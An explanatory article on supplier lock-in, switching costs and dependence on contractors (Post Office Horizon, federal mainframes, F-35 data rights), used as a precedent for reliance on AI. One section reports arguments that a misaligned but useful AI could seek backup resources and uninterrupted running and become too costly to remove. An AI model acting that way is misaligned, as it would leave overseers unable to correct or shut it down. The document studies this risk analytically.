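# Vendor lock-in and dependence on contractors as a precedent for reliance on AI

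## What supplier lock-in is and why it is compared with AI

Supplier lock-in, often called vendor lock-in, occurs when the cost of changing suppliers keeps a buyer with one it would not choose if starting afresh. It is common in computing, defence and other fields where buyers have to adapt their own work to what they buy. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) treat it as a precedent. They think people could come to depend on an AI system much as governments and companies have come to depend on certain suppliers, and could keep using it after they had good reason to stop.

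The British Post Office has had a contract with the technology company Fujitsu since 1999 for Horizon, the system that handles sales and accounts in its branches. According to the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*, more than 900 sub-postmasters, the people who run branches, were wrongly prosecuted after faulty Horizon software made money appear to be missing. By November 2025 the Post Office wanted to leave Fujitsu "as soon as possible", but that month it agreed to pay £41 million to extend the contract until March 2027. In a public notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), it explained that a change of contractor "cannot be made for technical reasons" because Horizon was an ageing platform that combined five systems and was written in outdated versions of its programming languages. The Post Office has since announced, in *All suppliers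 now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, that the consulting firm Accenture is taking over the daily running of Horizon while other firms help to build its successor.

### The basic terms

A switching cost is the one-time expense or loss a buyer incurs by changing suppliers. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces it to an investment specific to the current seller that the buyer would have to repeat for a new one. For example, staff who know one software package have to learn another, and an airline passenger who changes carrier gives up the miles collected towards a free flight. The Post Office's switching costs included moving its data, running two systems side by side, and the risk of losing know-how in the handover.

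Whether a switching cost locks a buyer in depends on how much better the alternative is. Suppose that a rival's system would serve a buyer £10 million better over the next ten years than the one it has, and that a newcomer would pay the same to install either. The newcomer takes the rival's. But if moving would cost the present user £15 million, that user would lose £5 million by it and does better to stay. Write *d* for the advantage of the best alternative over the present supplier (the incumbent) and *S* for the switching cost. The buyer is locked in when

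0 < *d* < *S*.

A buyer can decide correctly at every renewal and still spend decades with a system it would not choose today. *S* also depends on how much time the buyer has. The Post Office judged that nobody could have a replacement running by 31 March 2026, when its contract ran out, but a slower, phased move turned out to be feasible.

A party's outside option is the best it can do if the present relationship ends. For a buyer, this may be using another supplier, doing the work itself, or going without, after paying the cost of the change. For a supplier, it is what its staff and equipment could earn elsewhere. In a negotiation, the side with more to lose from a breakdown usually concedes more.

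Hold-up means demanding better terms after the other side has made investments that are worth little outside the relationship. A software firm holds up a customer if it doubles its maintenance fee after the customer has converted all its records to the firm's own format. Buyers can do it too, as when a carmaker presses for a discount from a parts maker that has just tooled up for a single model. A complete contract would prevent this, but sellers rarely commit to all their future prices and qualities. Klemperer explains that short-term contracts then govern a long-term relationship, and the seller gains market power after the first purchase.

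Critical dependence is reliance on a service whose interruption would do grave harm before a replacement could be running. It depends on how soon the harm would occur and how long replacement would take, so a buyer can be critically dependent without being locked in, or the reverse. A hospital may be able to switch between several oxygen suppliers at little expense, but if its supply fails and the reserve lasts six hours, a new supplier who can deliver tomorrow is no help. A company with an awkward old archive system may face a huge bill for replacing it but still be able to manage for a month without it. The hard cases are those where a buyer is both locked in and critically dependent.

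### What lock-in is not

Locked-in customers and contented ones look much the same from outside, since both keep renewing. They differ in what they would do if they were choosing for the first time, which is hard to observe. Klemperer notes that few studies try to measure switching costs directly, and that economists often have to infer them from prices and market shares. The Post Office is unusual because it has said it wants to leave. Long use is therefore weak evidence that a product is the best one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on AI risk that draws on the history of technology, attributes lock-in less to technical superiority than to coordination, organisational routines and sometimes chance events. One of its examples is the American railways, which had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War. The Union's victory did much to settle the standard.

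Lock-in is also easy to confuse with a sunk cost, which is money already spent that no later decision can recover. A buyer that paid £50 million for its present system should ignore that sum when deciding whether to switch, and count only what it would have to spend again with a new supplier, such as the cost of retraining staff or converting records. The Post Office's Horizon notice mixes the two. It said that changing contractor "would result in sunk costs", and listed higher running costs, dual running and the expense of exit and transition, all of which are future costs. Dual running and exit are switching costs in the strict sense. Higher running costs, if they lasted, would be a drawback of the alternative itself and would make *d* smaller. *Why do we need social singularity?* counts sunk costs among the sources of lock-in, and managers do sometimes keep a system because they dislike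 writing off what it cost. That may well be how organisations behave, but it does not change how much they would have to spend to leave.

Lock-in also does not require a market with a single seller. When there is only one seller, even new buyers have no choice, whereas a locked-in buyer may have alternatives that a new buyer could readily take up. The Post Office acknowledged that systems similar to Horizon were on sale, though none met all its needs without significant development. Sellers in markets with lock-in may compete fiercely, because a customer won today will be worth more later. Klemperer describes price wars and introductory offers that arise for this reason. Letting in a second seller therefore helps buyers who had only one to choose from, but does much less for a buyer who is locked in.

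### The argument from suppliers to AI

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a January 2026 essay that collects historical parallels for the dangers of very capable AI, makes nearly the whole argument under the heading of "institutional entrenchment". Most of its examples are technical systems and institutions that people kept despite known faults. They include hospital record software that clinicians dislike, banks that governments feel forced to rescue, and chemical plant control software with a core that "no one would choose if they were starting from scratch". That last description is nearly the definition of lock-in given above. The argument has the following steps, presented here with support from other writers.

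1. Good work brings deeper use. A buyer gives further tasks to a supplier that did the first ones well, and arranges its own records, staff and procedures around that supplier.

2. Deeper use raises the cost and time of replacement. The British government's guidance *Managing technical lock-in in the cloud* has a small example. A fully managed service for deploying applications helps a new team to get going quickly, but it also increases the team's dependence on the provider, and this becomes a constraint as the application grows more complex.

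3. Bargaining power shifts to the supplier. Wydler, in *Gaining Leverage Over Vendor Lock to Improve Acquisition Performance and Cost Efficiencies*, a paper for the American research organisation MITRE, observes that the US federal government often finds itself dependent on a single vendor and may then have little leverage over cost and performance.

4. Suppliers use that power against the buyer's interest, and buyers put up with it. The pattern that Klemperer calls "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing, a low price to win the customer and a high one afterwards, is the standard example in economics. Tolerating poor quality is another form of the same thing.

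5. Reliance on a single AI system has the same features. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect competition to push firms into handing more and more decisions to AI, because those that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over. If so, the human alternative shrinks even before the AI has replaced it, and the buyer's outside option gets worse.

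6. So a misaligned AI that works well could reach a position from which nobody removes it. It would not have to resist. On the account in *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, the operators keep such a system running because they judge disconnection to be more costly than the risk of leaving it in place. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar point: an organisation may keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, and still be unable to intervene for want of a workable alternative.

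Steps 1 to 4 are claims about suppliers that can be tested against the record of past contracts. Step 5 asserts a likeness, and Step 6 draws the conclusion, moving from bad terms to the more serious problem of a system that stays in place although its aims are wrong. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a forum essay on what makes systems hard to switch off, adds a political difficulty. People who benefit from a system have a reason to oppose its removal, so it may be unclear who the "we" pulling the plug would be.

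Step 5 concerns dependence on a single system, which is narrower than dependence on AI in general. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, use "AI lock-in" for excessive reliance on AI in general, which erodes human skills and leaves people exposed when AI is unavailable or compromised. A firm whose programmers can no longer work without AI is dependent in their sense even if it could quickly switch models. But it would not be locked in to any particular model, so step 6 would not follow for it without some further reason, such as a fault shared by all the available models.

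### Misaligned AI, and the difference between the company and the system

A misaligned AI is an AI system whose aims differ from those its developers and users intend. A system has an aim, in this sense, if its choices tend towards some outcome, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness. Such a system might do its work well for instrumental reasons, that is, as a means to something else. Developers withdraw a system that performs badly, and a withdrawn system can no longer further its aims. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a system that manages a supply chain. Backup suppliers, dedicated computing resources and uninterrupted running all help it to keep the chain efficient, so it may seek all of them without any desire for power. Sienicki and Sienicki write that continued operation could acquire instrumental value for a system, depending on its objective and the constraints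 on it.

Buyers' selection of useful systems adds to this effect. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reasons that nobody will knowingly deploy a misaligned system that is obviously useless, so those that are deployed will have proved highly useful in training and testing. That usefulness will make them hard to turn down, especially for a developer with competitors. This does not settle whether AI systems would be hard to shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that this claim still needs substantial further assumptions and evidence.

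In steps 1 to 4 the supplier is a company. In the case of AI, "supplier" could mean either the company that trains a model and sells access to it or the AI system itself. The company sets prices, writes the terms of use and can withdraw the product, and its owners profit from hold-up as the owners of any other supplier would. An AI system signs no contracts and collects no fees, so if it gained anything from being hard to replace, it would gain continued operation, wider access, or influence over decisions.

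A buyer can depend on an AI company without depending on a particular model, or on a model without depending on a particular company. A customer whose data, accounts and security arrangements all sit with one AI company may find it very expensive to leave, even though the company replaces the model every few months. Some developers publish their trained models for anyone to run, and a buyer that has built its work around one of these may be tied to the model but free to choose among many firms to host it. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction for society at large. They observe that much of the existing debate is about AI concentrating power in a small group of people, and they ask what happens if AI systems gain power at the expense of people generally.

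A misaligned model also works against the interests of the company that made it, not just those of its customers, so the company may want to withdraw it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* cites OpenAI's attempt to discontinue GPT-4o and move users to a successor. Users who had grown fond of the old model, or had built their work around it, campaigned against the change until the company reversed its decision. Some of them were probably locked in and others simply liked GPT-4o better, but it is unclear from the episode how many there were of each.

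## Switching costs: how the price of leaving becomes bargaining power

### The highest price an incumbent can charge

Suppose that a buyer needs a service for another *T* years and that a rival offers an equally good one for *c* a year. Moving to the rival costs *s*, once. (This is the switching cost, *S* in the previous section.) If the buyer leaves, it pays *cT* + *s* in all. If it stays with an incumbent that charges *p* a year, it pays *pT*. The buyer does no worse by staying as long as *pT* ≤ *cT* + *s*. Dividing both sides by *T* gives the highest price that the incumbent can charge and still keep the contract:

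*p* = *c* + *s*/*T*.

If a rival charges £100 million a year, switching costs £150 million and the need will last five years, the incumbent can charge up to 100 + 150/5 = £130 million a year. At that price, the buyer spends £650 million over the five years whether it stays or leaves. It should stay if the incumbent charges less and leave if it charges more. A buyer that stays at £130 million a year pays the incumbent £150 million more over five years than the rival would have charged, so the switching cost hurts the buyer even if it never switches.

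The annual premium depends heavily on how long the buyer will need the system. With two years to go the ceiling is £175 million, and with ten it is £115 million, though the total premium is £150 million in both cases. An incumbent can therefore charge the most per year near the end of a system's life, when the buyer has little time left to recover the cost of a move. For a one-year extension, like the one the Post Office bought for Horizon, the ceiling with these figures would be £250 million. Interest raises the ceiling a little, since the buyer would pay for the move now and collect the savings later. At 5 per cent, with bills due at the end of each year, the five-year ceiling is nearly £135 million.

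An incumbent can also take its premium by lowering quality instead of raising the price. It could match the rival's price of £100 million but provide a service worth £30 million a year less, with slower repairs, older features or unfixed faults. The amount of bad service a sensible buyer will tolerate grows with the cost of leaving, which makes steps 3 and 4 of the previous section's argument more exact. But once a fault costs the buyer more than *s*/*T* a year, the buyer has no financial reason to stay.

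The formula gives a ceiling, and the actual price may be well below it. Suppose that serving this buyer costs the incumbent £100 million a year. It would rather lose the contract than accept less, so the price will fall somewhere between £100 million and £130 million. If the buyer is a strong enough bargainer to keep a share *b* of the £30 million in dispute, it pays

*p* = *c* + (1 − *b*)*s*/*T*,

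which is £115 million if the two sides split the difference and £110 million if the buyer keeps two-thirds. The buyer's share tends to be larger when the supplier's own outside option is poor, for example because this is its biggest customer.

Both sides may also be unsure how large *s* is. A supplier that overestimates it and asks for £140 million will lose the contract. Buyers therefore want suppliers to think *s* is low. Cabral and Greenstein (1990), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, doubt that a buyer could credibly disclose a low switching cost, because a buyer with a high switching cost would gain from making the same claim. Moving part of the work to a rival as a trial would probably be more convincing.

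### Low opening prices

The main objection to this argument is that suppliers can also predict these later profits before they bid for the first contract. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics of switching costs, explain that firms compete in advance for the power they will have later. Suppose a buyer needs a service for ten years and will sign two five-year contracts. Every bidder's own cost is £100 million a year, and every bidder knows that the winner can charge £130 million a year in the second contract. Winning the first contract therefore brings an extra £150 million later, so competition pushes its price down to £70 million a year. The buyer pays £350 million in the first five years and £650 million in the next five, for a total of £1 billion, which is what it would have paid at £100 million a year with no switching cost.

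Klemperer notes that in the simplest models, the low initial price fully makes up for the later "rip-off". A high renewal price is therefore weak evidence that a buyer has done badly over the life of a system. To judge that, one would also need to know what the buyer paid at the start.

Farrell and Klemperer accept this reasoning but think markets usually fall short of it. Firms that already have locked-in customers tend to rely on them for profit and make little effort to win one another's, which lets them all keep some of that profit. A firm that wins no customers today can still expect to attract some of its rivals' more mobile customers later, so it has less reason to compete hard now. Buyers who expect a high price later are also less attracted by a low one today, which weakens the incentive to offer it. Some of the money firms do spend on winning customers goes to marketing, which does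 not compensate buyers.

Low initial prices followed by high later ones also distort what people buy. In Klemperer's example, a printer sells below cost but needs expensive ink, so people buy a better printer than they need and then print too little. High renewal prices also distort buyers' decisions about when to leave. In the example above, the incumbent asks £130 million because it believes that moving would cost £150 million. If the true figure is £120 million, the buyer will pay at most £124 million to stay, so it leaves. The £120 million of work spent on the move is wasted, because the old supplier could have kept providing the service as cheaply as the new one.

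When these surveys appeared, there was little evidence on the net effect of switching costs. Klemperer found little convincing empirical work but cited laboratory experiments suggesting that switching costs raise profits. Farrell and Klemperer thought switching costs were more likely to raise prices than lower them.

They add that the early discount may go to someone other than the person who later pays the high price, in which case it doesn't compensate that person. A government department is formally one buyer throughout, but the official who signs a cheap first contract may have moved on by the time a successor has to find the money for the renewal. The first official has good reason to value the discount and little reason to worry about the cost of renewal.

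A seller can most easily charge a low price first and a high one later when it can tell new customers from locked-in ones, as it can when it negotiates each contract separately. Most large government contracts are negotiated this way, as are many big software renewals, including those that raised prices for users of VMware's software for running virtual computers. A seller that has to offer everyone a single price must compromise between the low price and the high one. Farrell and Klemperer describe a "fat-cat" effect in such markets, where the firm with the most existing customers gains most from a high price, so a newcomer can undercut it among first-time buyers. Large market shares then tend to shrink. Switching costs can thus help a firm keep its old customers while making it easier for small rivals to get started.

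### Needs that the first contract did not foresee

The argument from opening discounts works best when both sides can foresee what they will later bargain about. A ten-year contract for a computer system cannot list every change the buyer will want. Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves some future circumstances unsettled. The parties have to settle those when they arise, and by then their positions have changed. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation" in a 1985 passage that Farrell and Klemperer quote. Several firms compete on equal terms for the first contract, but afterwards the winner has an advantage over the others because it owns or controls assets specific to the transaction.

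Suppose that in the third year a buyer wants its system to handle a new kind of payment. The change would cost the incumbent £10 million to make and is worth £60 million to the buyer. No outsider can alter the system, so the buyer can accept the incumbent's terms, go without the change, or replace the whole system, at a switching cost of £150 million. The incumbent can therefore ask for nearly £60 million for £10 million of work. If a new law requires the change, the most the incumbent can charge rises to a rival's price plus the cost of switching. This is known as hold-up, and it can happen even if the basic annual price is fixed and fair.

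Bidders who expect to profit from such requests may bid lower for the first contract. Farrell and Klemperer point out that it can be efficient to accept hold-up and compensate the likely victim in advance. But the discount can only reflect what bidders expect on average, so a buyer whose needs change more than usual loses overall. Some worthwhile changes will also not be made. If a change would cost the incumbent £10 million and is worth £40 million to the buyer, but the incumbent asks £50 million, the buyer refuses and a gain of £30 million is lost. A buyer that fears hold-up may also avoid adapting its work closely to the supplier's product, and so get less out of it.

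Compensation in advance also requires someone to have foreseen the danger. If a serious fault comes to light only after the buyer has arranged its work around a system, the opening price will not have allowed for it. This matters for step 6 of the argument about AI, because a misaligned system that had done well in every test would have a fault of this kind. A low price in the first year would not compensate the buyer for it, and leaving would cost just as much as if the system had been sound.

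### A second source as a commitment

The prospect of hold-up also hurts sellers, because wary buyers stay away. *Second Sourcing as a Commitment*, a 1987 paper by Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini, considers why a monopolist might therefore want to attract a competitor. Customers who have to spend money to start using a product will hesitate if they expect its only maker to raise the price afterward. The maker can promise not to, but it will be tempted to break the promise. If it licenses another firm to make the same product, it gives up much of its power to raise the price. Customers then have less to fear, and the extra sales may be worth more to the maker than the monopoly it gave up.

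In the running example, suppose that moving to the licensed firm costs only £20 million, because the product is the same and staff need hardly any retraining. The ceiling falls from £130 million to 100 + 20/5 = £104 million a year. A buyer that expected to pay the full premium could therefore spend up to £26 million a year to keep the second source available without being worse off. The second source is worth less to a buyer that would have bargained away part of the premium anyway.

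A second-source arrangement has to be hard to undo, so the second firm needs the designs, a working production line and an irrevocable right to keep selling the product. The second firm can then take over if the original maker raises its price or goes bankrupt, but it cannot protect the buyer from a flaw in the design, because both firms' products will have it. Similarly, a misaligned AI model will be misaligned whichever company hosts it.

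### What it cost federal agencies to leave a mainframe

Much of the best evidence on switching costs comes from mainframes, the large central computers on which organisations ran payrolls and kept records. By the 1970s, many US federal agencies had built up programs that worked on only one maker's machines. Hardware was getting cheaper, and software made up a growing share of the total cost. When an agency outgrew its computer, it could buy a larger compatible one from the same maker without giving other firms a chance to compete, or it could invite bids and risk having to convert all its programs.

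The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined six purchases in which agencies switched computer suppliers. *Conversion* (GAO, 1980) counted the cost of reworking programs, retraining staff, running the old and new computers together and altering buildings to house both. All six sites had underestimated the cost and time of converting their programs. GAO then compared the bids again using corrected figures. In two cases, the incumbent would have won. In another, the newcomer would still have won because its price was low enough to cover the conversion. In the remaining three, the incumbent had declined to bid, stopped making computers or been disqualified. GAO estimated that better forecasts could have saved about $5.1 million across the six purchases.

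Six cases are too few to show how common the problem was, but they do show that the buyers did not know *s*. GAO explains that a site might convert only once in eight years, and by then the people who had done it before could have left, often without recording what it had cost. In the formula, the buyer compares two known totals, but these agencies were comparing a firm price with a guess that was too low. They therefore left too readily, whereas a buyer that overestimates the cost of moving will stay too long and pay too much.

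Greenstein (1995), in *Lock-in and the costs of switching mainframe computer vendors*, used several other agency studies and concluded that mainframes of the late 1970s had many of the features people associate with lock-in, but that many other factors weakened it. Lock-in affected the outcome in several well-documented cases, but it was unclear whether it did so across a wide range of purchases.

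Buyers also had some control over how tied they became. Greenstein (1997) traces most of the switching costs to operating systems and application software, and describes users who considered a future change of supplier in their daily programming decisions, such as which language to use. According to GAO, programs in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, typically ran only on the make of computer for which they were written. A standard language such as COBOL was much less tied to one machine, so an agency could lower its future switching costs by insisting on it.

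### Whether incumbents won more often

If switching costs matter, incumbents should win more than their share of new contracts. Greenstein (1990) tested this in *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement*, using successive government inventories to work out which office had acquired which mainframe between 1972 and 1983. The analysis covers offices that previously had systems from no more than one maker. It uses 559 purchases, or 613 when it includes machines from two firms that had sold their computer businesses to rivals. A multinomial logit model estimates the odds that each of the five largest makers would win a purchase, given the equipment already on site, the size and type of system the office wanted, and the part of government it belonged to.

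Simple counts show that many offices stayed with their supplier. Among offices with a single previous supplier, 84 per cent of Honeywell's customers bought from Honeywell again, compared with 73 per cent for Univac, 60 per cent for Burroughs, 56 per cent for IBM and 46 per cent for Control Data. In the basic statistical model, having a system on site multiplied a maker's odds of winning the next purchase by between five and six, on top of a smaller advantage from having sold the office any computer equipment at all. The amount of money or computing capacity the office had tied up with the maker added little. Greenstein suggests this could be because most switching costs are one-time setup costs, such as learning an operating system, which small users bear as well as large ones.

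IBM's 56 per cent was puzzling, because about 90 per cent of its private customers stayed with it. Many people in the field blamed Jack Brooks, a congressman with great influence over federal computer purchases, who they believed favored IBM's competitors. Greenstein found a more technical explanation. Just over 40 per cent of the purchases by IBM's existing federal customers came from offices with machines from the 1400 series, an old line whose users could not easily move up to IBM's newer 360 and 370 families. Offices that already had a 360 or 370 chose IBM again about as often as other makers' customers stayed with those makers. IBM had no apparent incumbent's advantage in offices that had only its older machines.

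The *s* in the formula is therefore the cost of moving to a rival minus the cost of moving to whatever the incumbent will offer next. Suppose a rival's system would cost £150 million to adopt, but the incumbent is retiring its old product and the successor would cost £120 million to adopt. Only the £30 million difference still ties the buyer to the incumbent. Over five years, that is worth a premium of £6 million a year, down from £30 million a year when the buyer could keep the old product. A supplier that makes its own customers start again gives up most of its hold on them. An AI company that withdraws a model takes the same risk if the replacement needs as much reworking as a competitor's model would.

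Greenstein warns that such data cannot separate lock-in from satisfaction. The result about IBM's product families is evidence that satisfaction is not the whole explanation, because a general liking for IBM should also have kept the owners of its older machines. The version published in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, Greenstein (1993), reports the same two main findings, on incumbency and compatibility. The study is good evidence that incumbents had an advantage, but it does not measure the premium *s*/*T*, because it covers who won and not what they charged.

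### When a buyer gains by ignoring its switching costs

Cabral and Greenstein show that it can be a mistake for an agency to add conversion costs to a newcomer's bid before comparing it with the incumbent's, because the rule for comparing bids changes what suppliers bid. GAO assumed that agencies should add these costs, which seems sensible because an agency that switches will have to pay them.

The model has two suppliers with identical machines and different costs. Suppose a system costs one of them $100 million to provide and the other $110 million, and switching suppliers costs an office another $30 million. Everyone knows these figures. If the government counts the switching cost, an incumbent can charge its rival's cost plus $30 million. If the government ignores it, the cheaper supplier wins every contract at just under $110 million, and offices that used the other supplier have to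 switch. The government's total cost per office, in millions of dollars, is then as follows.

| Office's present supplier | Switching cost counted | Switching cost ignored |
|---|---|---|
| The cheaper one | 140 | 110 |
| The dearer one | 130 | 110 + 30 = 140 |

Ignoring the switching cost saves the government $30 million on each office that already uses the cheaper supplier, because that supplier can no longer exploit its position. It wastes $10 million on each office that uses the more expensive supplier, because that office pays for a move it would have been better off avoiding. With these numbers, the policy saves the government money overall if fewer than three-quarters of its offices are tied to the more expensive supplier.

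The rule of ignoring switching costs when comparing bids is hard to keep. Once the bids are in, an office would rather accept its current supplier's bid of $110 million than pay a newcomer the same amount and spend another $30 million on moving. If suppliers expect the office to give way, the incumbent will bid higher, so the decision has to rest with somebody who will keep to the rule. In the federal case this was the General Services Administration, which ran large computer purchases for other agencies. Many of those involved believed that it gave little weight to conversion costs until the end of the 1970s. Agencies complained of unnecessary switching. Cabral and Greenstein reply that making incumbents compete entails some unnecessary switching, and that complaints are to be expected when each office has to pay for its own conversion.

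The government can also commit to counting only a fraction of the switching cost, which reduces the incumbent's premium to that fraction. In the earlier British example, a firm rule that only half of the £150 million counts would lower the ceiling from £130 million to £115 million, the same reduction that equal bargaining strength would produce. In one of Cabral and Greenstein's numerical cases, where half the offices use each supplier, the best policy is to count about a fifth of the switching cost.

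They do not conclude that the old federal policy was right. That depends on whether big incumbents such as IBM and Univac had lower costs than their challengers, and they found no discussion of this in the records of the debate. The model also assumes that switching is merely expensive. A critically dependent buyer could not credibly commit to ignoring the cost of leaving if a failed switch would stop hospital care or tax collection.

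### Why users were slow to give up the mainframe

In the late 1980s, client/server systems began to compete with the mainframe. In these systems, personal computers on people's desks (the clients) share work over a network with more powerful machines (the servers). The trade press expected customers to switch quickly, but the change was slow. One popular explanation was that IBM and other mainframe makers had locked their customers in.

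Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, tested this against several other explanations. They used a market research firm's annual surveys to follow 12,545 American sites that had a mainframe in 1989, close to 60 per cent of all such sites in the country. They recorded when each site acquired its first server and when it removed its last mainframe, up to the end of 1994, and estimated how well the software it used in 1989 predicted these dates. A large share of software bought from the mainframe's maker indicated close ties to that vendor. A large share of programs written in-house could mean either that the computer department had the power to resist change or that the site had unusual needs. Complex database and communications software indicated that the organisation's work depended heavily on computing.

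Sites with close ties to their vendor started moving from mainframes to servers later, but once they had started, they were not clearly slower to remove the last mainframe. The software most strongly associated with keeping a mainframe came from independent firms that had written for a single type of mainframe, often for markets too small to pay for a new version. The mainframe makers had meanwhile rewritten their own main programs to run on the new systems. Bresnahan and Greenstein therefore reject vendor lock-in as the explanation. They also reject the idea that computer departments obstructed the change to protect their own position. At sites with complex software, a typical increase in the share of in-house programs delayed the first server by 10 to 15 per cent but did not delay the end of the process.

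Their own explanation is what they call co-invention, the work users have to do to make a new technology useful to them. A bank that changes its computer system may also have to change job descriptions, reporting lines and how it deals with customers, and it cannot buy most of this ready-made. Engineering and scientific sites, where the computer mainly did calculations, moved first. Banks, insurers and state and local governments were among the last, even though organisations with complex systems had the most to gain in the long run. Many sites also ran the old and new systems side by side in case of failure, which could mean paying twice for computers and software that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

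The evidence on how sites began moving from mainframes to servers is better than the evidence on how they finished. About 7,500 of the sites had acquired some kind of server by the end of 1994, but only 1,857 had removed their last mainframe within the period. These results are compatible with some vendor lock-in that lasted a few years, but much harder to reconcile with permanent lock-in, especially as the mainframe makers' sales and profits fell sharply during the change.

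"Lock-in" also has a narrower meaning in this study than in the earlier definition. Bresnahan and Greenstein reject the idea that the vendor's own products and tactics held users back. The cost of reworking an organisation is still a switching cost, and a site that keeps its mainframe only because of that cost is locked in. But the site is tied to a technology and a way of working, which does not always give the vendor bargaining power. Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi all made IBM-compatible mainframes, so a customer could leave IBM and keep its programs. Leaving the mainframe itself was harder, most of all for organisations that had built most of their work around it.

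## Proprietary knowledge: weapons that only the manufacturer can repair

Unlike IBM's mainframe customers, the owner of a modern fighter aircraft can rarely buy a compatible product from another firm. The manufacturer holds the drawings, test procedures and software code needed to repair the aircraft, alter it or invite another firm to bid for the work. Customers of an AI company that keeps its trained model secret are in a similar position. To leave the manufacturer, the aircraft's owner must either reverse-engineer the parts or buy the knowledge from the manufacturer, since no other firm can sell it.

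### Rights, documents and delivery

Technical data rights are a buyer's legal rights to use and share the designs and manuals for what it has bought. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that in American defence contracts these rights depend mainly on who paid for the design.

| Right | When it usually applies | What the government may do with the data |
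|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | The government paid for all the development | Use it and share it with anyone |
| Government purpose | The government and the firm both paid | Share it with other firms for government work |
| Limited | The firm paid | Use it internally, but generally not make the item or pass the data to another firm |
| Specifically negotiated | The two sides agree on special terms | Whatever the contract allows, but never less than limited rights |

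No matter who paid, the government also gets unlimited rights to data on an item's size, connections and performance, and to most of the data needed to operate and maintain it.

A buyer that wants competition for repairs needs both detailed technical documents and the right to pass them on. The Defense Department orders many of these documents as a technical data package, which comes in three levels of detail. A conceptual package may hold little more than sketches and a performance specification. A developmental package has enough detail for prototypes and for limited production by the original designer or with its help. A product-level package allows any competent manufacturer to make an identical item without the designer's help. If the department has complete drawings but only limited rights, military mechanics can use them to study a part, but the department normally cannot send them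 to a rival workshop for a quote.

Even data the government has paid for may arrive in a form it cannot use. The Navy's F/A-18 fighter office checks 5 per cent of the documents in each delivery and returns the whole delivery if it finds an error. It told GAO that it rejects 80 per cent of deliveries because the contractor has put the wrong restrictions on them. The office for Lockheed Martin's newer F-35 fighter often receives outdated copies, and pays for access to the contractor's systems to see the current versions. Acquisition Talk's *Does Lockheed own all F-35 data created by military users?* (2019) quotes Eric Fick, a general who led the F-35 programme, on government documents that went into a system and came back with Lockheed's proprietary markings. Fick called this frustrating but said it did not stop the work.

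### Why data costs least before the contract

Suppose having a weapon's repair data would save the buyer $500 million over the life of the system, and giving it up would cost any manufacturer $300 million in repair profits. While several firms are competing for the contract, none can charge much more than $300 million for the data, because a rival would charge less. After the award, only the winner has the data, and it can charge up to $500 million.

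Technical data is expensive even when bought early, because the price has to make up for the repair profits that bidders would otherwise expect. A department short of money will be tempted to leave the data out and accept a cheaper aircraft. The buyer also knows least at this stage about what it will need. Officials told GAO that programmes sometimes ask for too much data, which raises the price or leads firms to refuse to bid. Since 2017 the law has required the department to negotiate a price for technical data before choosing a contractor, wherever practicable.

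The Army tried several times to get unlimited rights to the data for its base Stryker armoured vehicle from the manufacturer, and failed. In 2024 it signed a support contract with that firm, without competition, for about $534 million over five years. But when it invited bids to fit the Stryker with a new 30-millimetre gun system, it gave better ratings to firms that offered more data, and obtained a complete product-level data package. The comparison is rough, because a whole vehicle and an added weapon are different purchases, but the Army did better when it could still choose among suppliers.

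### How the F-35 came to depend on its manufacturer

The F-35 is the Defense Department's most expensive weapon system. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the American fleet will cost an estimated $1.6 trillion to operate and maintain up to 2088. The programme began under Total System Performance Responsibility, an approach that made the contractor responsible for keeping the whole system working and reduced government oversight. Former Pentagon acquisition chief Frank Kendall describes this in Janes' *Contractor-reliant F-35 model a legacy of Total System Performance Responsibility* as a well-intentioned reform that did not work as expected.

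The government did not buy the F-35's technical data. In Aviation Week's *JPO Links F-35 Sustainment Package To Demand For Data Rights*, Fick said that the original 2001 contract gave Lockheed control of sustainment (maintenance, spare parts and other support), including the rights to the underlying data. Accounts differ on how carefully the government made this choice. Officials quoted in GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) said the department had judged that the data was not worth the cost. An Atlantic Council commentary cites a trade journalist's report that "little thought was given" to who owned the data.

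The F-35 is therefore a poor example of step 1 in the argument about AI, in which good work leads a buyer to rely more on a supplier. The government handed over control, partly to save money, before Lockheed had delivered any production aircraft.

### What mechanics could not do

For its 2023 report, GAO visited two repair depots and three air bases and surveyed all 15 installations with F-35 squadrons. Mechanics at all three bases said they could not make simple repairs they had long made on other fighters. On one deployment, a unit had to fly a manufacturer's representative to its ship by helicopter to fix an ejection seat. When mechanics found a fault their manuals did not cover, they could send the part back to its maker or ask the contractor for guidance, which could take 60 days or more.

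They also lacked part numbers, which Lockheed kept in a database they could not open. All 14 installations that answered a question about this relied on contractors for part numbers to some extent, and three always did. The services already maintain the software of other aircraft, but they did not have the source code for the F-35's software, which runs to more than eight million lines.

In March 2023, military depots took an average of 72 days to repair a component. Programme officials said this was more than twice as fast as the original manufacturers. The depots could repair only some kinds of component, and these may have been easier to fix. Still, 73 per cent of components went back to the manufacturers because the depots were nearly 12 years behind schedule in setting up repair work.

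Missing data was only one cause of that delay. The F-35 joint programme office told GAO that the main reason had historically been a lack of funding from the services, which preferred to spend on new aircraft. Distrust between companies also contributed. One major subcontractor hesitated to share its data with the government because it did not want Lockheed to get it.

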